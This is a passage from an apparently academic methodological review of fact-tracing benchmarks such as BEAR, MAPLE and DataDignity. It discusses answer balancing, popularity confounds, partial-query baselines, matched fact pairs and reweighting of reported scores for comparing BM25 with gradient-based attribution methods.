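Wiland and colleagues built BEAR to measure recall, and Sindlinger and colleagues later used it for tracing. Two of its builders independently reviewed 234 relations and removed about two-thirds. They dropped "residence" because people move, and "made from material" because Wikidata often lists only a few of an object's materials. A person can recognise a relation whose lists are usually incomplete, whereas an automatic filter can't detect answers missing from the data. However, removing a whole relation also discards its usable facts.

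The large version of BEAR has 40,916 facts across 78 relations. Each fact has one correct answer, and within a relation every answer occurs equally often. The small version has 7,731 facts. It has about 150 facts for each of 46 many-to-one relations, with at most 25 possible answers per relation, and up to 60 facts for each of 14 one-to-one relations.

Balancing the answers within a relation removes most of the benefit of guessing. If a relation has 23 equally common answers, a program that always gives the same one scores about 4%. On LAMA, always giving the most common answer for a relation scores an average of 22%. The answers to real questions are less evenly distributed, so a developer who wants to trace the answers that users receive would need many more facts with answers such as "English" than BEAR contains.

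BEAR's entity selection also reintroduces popularity as a confound. Wiland and colleagues preferred entities with Wikipedia pages in many languages. For the small version, they excluded entities with fewer than 10,000 page views between 2016 and 2023. They then took the most viewed subjects for the N-1 relations but a random sample for the 1-1 relations. The N-1 subjects are therefore probably more popular, so comparing the two relation types on BEAR also means comparing two levels of popularity.

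Later filtering can also undo the balance of answers in a benchmark. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only facts with enough support in the training text, which was 8% of BEAR's facts for Common Corpus and 42% for Wikipedia. This filter does not ensure that the remaining answers are balanced. A benchmark's description should therefore cover both the original facts and those finally scored.

### Asking a language model whether a question has one answer

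In *MAPLE*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted questions with a single answer for testing techniques that help models recall facts. They extracted facts from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia and checked Wikidata for other answers. They then had a language model label each question SINGLE, MULTIPLE or UNSURE, and kept only those labelled SINGLE.

Their instructions use MULTIPLE for facts with several answers at once, answers that have changed over time, or answers that depend on how things are classified. Microsoft's headquarters counts as MULTIPLE because the company moved from Albuquerque to Redmond. A filter like this can catch alternative answers that a knowledge base doesn't list.

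The rule is hard to apply consistently. The instructions list "capitals that changed" as a reason for MULTIPLE, but one worked example labels Italy's capital SINGLE on the grounds that it has not changed. Turin and Florence were both capitals of the Kingdom of Italy before Rome. Applying the rule strictly would remove many ordinary questions.

Dropping the UNSURE questions may also favour popular subjects, because a language model is more often unsure about obscure ones. The worked example of an UNSURE question concerns a class of Japanese destroyer. Only 7.4% of the facts in the finished benchmark are in the least popular group. Joo and colleagues attribute this to their limits on relations and subject areas, but dropping the UNSURE questions could have contributed.

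The three popularity groups were the top 10% of entities by page views, the middle 40% and the bottom 10%. The gaps between the groups, each 20% of entities, make a difference between popular and obscure facts easier to detect. But an average over the groups leaves out the 40% of entities that fall in the gaps.

The last filter would be the most useful one for fact tracing. For each fact, Joo and colleagues looked for a Wikipedia sentence that names both entities and from which their extraction program recovers the fact. They kept the fact only if that exact sentence appears in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. Of 3,254 facts, 1,303 passed. In a tracing benchmark built this way, every fact would have at least one document to find. But the benchmark would also favour facts stated in a single sentence that names both entities, which are the easiest for BM25.

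All three selections exclude questions with several known answers, which Joo and colleagues list as a limitation. The exclusion makes labels cleaner, but it leaves out much of what models learn, including people's occupations, films' casts and countries' neighbours.

### Near-copies that do not support the answer

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, controlled the documents as well as the facts. They had three language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and events, and used another check to discard titles that seemed to refer to something real. For each article, they generated five questions with answers of at most five words. They also made three kinds of variants:

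- paraphrases, which keep the facts and change the wording,
- articles on an unrelated topic with the facts hidden inside them, and
- "anti-documents", which keep the topic's name and most of the wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions.

They trained nine models on the text, asked them the questions, and scored each method by whether its top ten documents for each response included a valid one. Valid documents are the original article and the first two kinds of variants, not the anti-documents.

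As in FTRACE-Synth, invented subjects rule out saturation from earlier training. Few names should be ambiguous, and the researchers know how many documents they wrote about each fact. Articles can still share an answer, because the procedure doesn't limit how many do.

The anti-documents stop a method from succeeding by matching only the rare name. Suppose an invented article contains the sentence "The Veldran Bridge opened in 1911", and its anti-document has "The Veldran Bridge opened to great celebration" instead. Both contain the name, but BM25 can still tell them apart if its query includes the answer, because only the first sentence contains "1911". To test BM25 as fact-tracing researchers use it, a benchmark would need near-copies that contain both the name and the answer but don't state the fact, such as "The Veldran Bridge was still unfinished in 1911".

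The labels also have weaknesses. An anti-document can contain an altered fact, for example that the bridge opened in 1921. If a model trained on it answers "1921", the anti-document is probably the source, but the benchmark counts tracing the answer to it as an error. Conversely, the benchmark counts hidden-fact articles as correct sources, but some may not let a reader conclude the fact, because their prompt asks for the answer's meaning inside an unrelated article, possibly as a pun.

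On plain questions, the best of eleven text-search methods put a valid document in its top ten 55.7% of the time. A ranking model that Li and colleagues trained for the task, partly on anti-documents, reached 77.2%. They tested neither BM25 nor a gradient-based attribution method, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how those two compare. They did test MinHash, which measures word overlap, and it scored below 1%. But MinHash compares whole sets of words, and a short question contains only a tiny fraction of the words in a long article, even the right one.

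### Reporting scores for each kind of fact

Most of the reporting practices that would expose a confound are in use somewhere, but few are in use for comparing fact-tracing methods:

| Practice | Where researchers use it | For comparing tracing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by relation type | Tests of recall | Proposal |
| Scores by fact frequency | Invented facts; one method alone on real facts | Proposal for real facts |
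| Scores by answer frequency | No known use | Proposal |
| Baselines that see only the answer | FTRACE | In use, but rare |
| Baselines that see only the subject | No known use | Proposal |
| Accepting every true answer | Tests of recall, knowledge-base completion | Proposal |
| Matched pairs of facts | Partly, in a test of fact search | Proposal |
| Reweighting to a stated mix | Knowledge-base completion | Proposal |

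BEAR shows how to report by relation type, and also a pitfall. GPT-2 scores 9.4% on its 1-1 relations and 14.0% on its N-1 relations, which looks like a real difference. But the 1-1 questions offer more possible answers, so random guessing scores 1.7% on them and 5.1% on the others. A simple correction is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}},$$

which gives 7.8% and 9.4%, so about two-thirds of the gap disappears. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, proposed new measures for the same purpose, to make rankings comparable across datasets of different sizes. Fact tracing needs such a correction when the number of labelled proponents varies and the candidate sets are small.

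Researchers also have to define their relation types. Petroni and colleagues counted 16 of LAMA's 41 relations as N-M. A table in the BEAR paper, which uses other researchers' figures, lists 34 N-M relations but only 1,035 N-M facts out of 31,479. Presumably, the table labels a relation N-M if any of its subjects has several answers, and few subjects do. It is therefore better to record the number of known answers for each query than to give every fact its relation's label.

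Studies should report scores by frequency band, because an average can hide how scores change with frequency. In one set of experiments by Yu and colleagues on invented facts, BM25 averaged 0.96, but its score fell from 1.00 with one document per fact to 0.89 with 50. A version of TracIn rose from 0.10 to 0.14, so BM25's lead over it narrowed from 0.90 to 0.75. For real facts, studies should also report the average number of labelled proponents in each band, because a fact's frequency and its number of labelled proponents can differ widely.

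An answer's frequency should be the number of documents that contain it. BEAR spreads its answers evenly across queries, so counting queries would make them all look equally common, even if one appears in a thousand times as many documents as another.

### Baselines that see part of the query

A search that uses only the subject's name shows how much of BM25's score comes from finding the right subject. For rare subjects it could be nearly all of it. Suppose five sentences name a subject and two of them are labelled proponents. A search that returns those five in random order has an expected reciprocal rank of

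$$0.4\times 1 + 0.3\times\tfrac12 + 0.2\times\tfrac13 + 0.1\times\tfrac14 \approx 0.64.$$

BM25 averaged 0.592 on Chang and colleagues' T-REx facts. If a search using only the subject scored close to that on the same facts, the benchmark would mostly test name matching.

FTRACE's Random-Target baseline, which sees only the answer, is the corresponding check for shared answers. Li and colleagues also ran their text-search methods on the model's response alone and on the question and response together. Using the response alone, one method found a valid document for 57.5% of plain questions with TinyLlama, but only 7.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the question raised these figures to 77.1% and 70.9%. The questions were the same, so the models' responses must differ in how much useful information they contain, perhaps because some repeat the subject's name. Papers that report an answer-only baseline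 should therefore state whether it sees the bare answer or a full response.

Gradient methods need the same check. Replacing "Mishal Husain" with "this person" in the query and recomputing the gradient would show how much the ranking depends on her name.

### Accepting every true answer

A benchmark can stop penalising true alternatives in two ways. It can accept a different true answer from the model, so if the model says that Ricky Gervais is an actor, the benchmark traces "actor" instead of "comedian". It can also accept documents that state a different true answer, so a sentence about Germany's border with Denmark would count as correct for the Poland query.

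The second change also alters the task, from finding the source of one fact to finding the sources of the model's information about Germany's borders. It makes most sense as an extra score beside the strict one. The important result is how much each method gains over its strict score. If TrackStar gained 0.10 and BM25 gained 0.02, strict labels would have accounted for 0.08 of BM25's lead. Before computing the extra score, someone would have to find the true answers missing from the knowledge base, by hand or with an entailment model.

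### Matched pairs

Separate scores by relation type still mix several causes, because N-M facts may also be more frequent or have commoner answers. Pairs of facts that agree on everything except one feature come closer to an experiment:

| Feature to vary | First fact | Second fact | Keep equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | A person's father | One of the same person's four siblings | Subject, fact frequency |
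| Fact frequency | Someone born in Paris, in 20 documents | Someone else born in Paris, in 2,000 | Relation, answer |
| Answer frequency | Someone born in Paris | Someone born in a small village | Relation, fact frequency |
| Ambiguous name | An Australian park with a unique name | A Victoria Park in Australia | Relation, answer, fact frequency |

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes close to the first row. Its benchmark removes ambiguous names and covers 1,382 entities, each with the same four relations as the others in its subject area (father, mother, spouse and sibling for family facts). Because each entity has four facts, the benchmark can test whether a method picks the right relation separately from whether it finds the right entity.

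For the $i$-th of $n$ pairs, let $B_i$ and $G_i$ be the reciprocal ranks of BM25 and a gradient method on the first fact, and $B'_i$ and $G'_i$ those on the second. The feature's effect on BM25's lead is the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(B'_i-G'_i)-(B_i-G_i)\Big].$$

Suppose BM25 ranks a labelled proponent first for both facts, and the gradient method's highest-ranked labelled proponent is second for the father and fourth for the sibling. BM25 then leads in reciprocal rank by 0.5 for the father and 0.75 for the sibling, so the pair contributes $0.75-0.5=0.25$.

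This requires many facts. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.8, 30 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.29, which is more than BM25's lead over TrackStar on T-REx. With 500 pairs, the margin is 0.07. Exact matches are also scarce among real facts. For example, a person's siblings may appear in lists more often than the father does, and list sentences may cause their own problems. Invented facts can be matched exactly, but their text is less natural.

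### Reweighting to a stated mix

If a benchmark reports the average score for each group of facts, readers can compute the overall score for any mix of groups. When group $g$ has an average score $s_g$ and makes up a share $w_g$ of the mix, the overall score is $\sum_g w_g s_g$.

Researchers in knowledge-base completion already do something similar. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) describes stratified versions of MRR that weight results by entity frequency, and reports that some models do much worse on rare entities than the usual scores suggest. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) criticises an earlier measure for using only the frequency of the missing entity, and also uses how common each relation is for a given entity.

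Chang and colleagues' published scores allow one small reweighting. Weighting the scores for correctly and wrongly answered facts by their shares of the full pool, instead of the sample, gives these results:

| | As published | Reweighted to 32% correct |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, MRR | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| TrackStar, MRR | 0.365 | 0.372 |
| BM25, tail-patch score | +0.41 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar, tail-patch score | +0.90 | +1.18 |

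BM25's lead in MRR barely changes, falling from 0.227 to 0.220. The tail-patch scores rise by about a third, because another training step helps more with facts the model doesn't know. The calculation assumes that the sampled facts in each group resemble those in the pool. This is only roughly true, because Chang and colleagues limited common answers and balanced the frequencies.

Reweighting also can't show how the methods compare on facts with several listed answers, because the selection removed all such facts from the sample.
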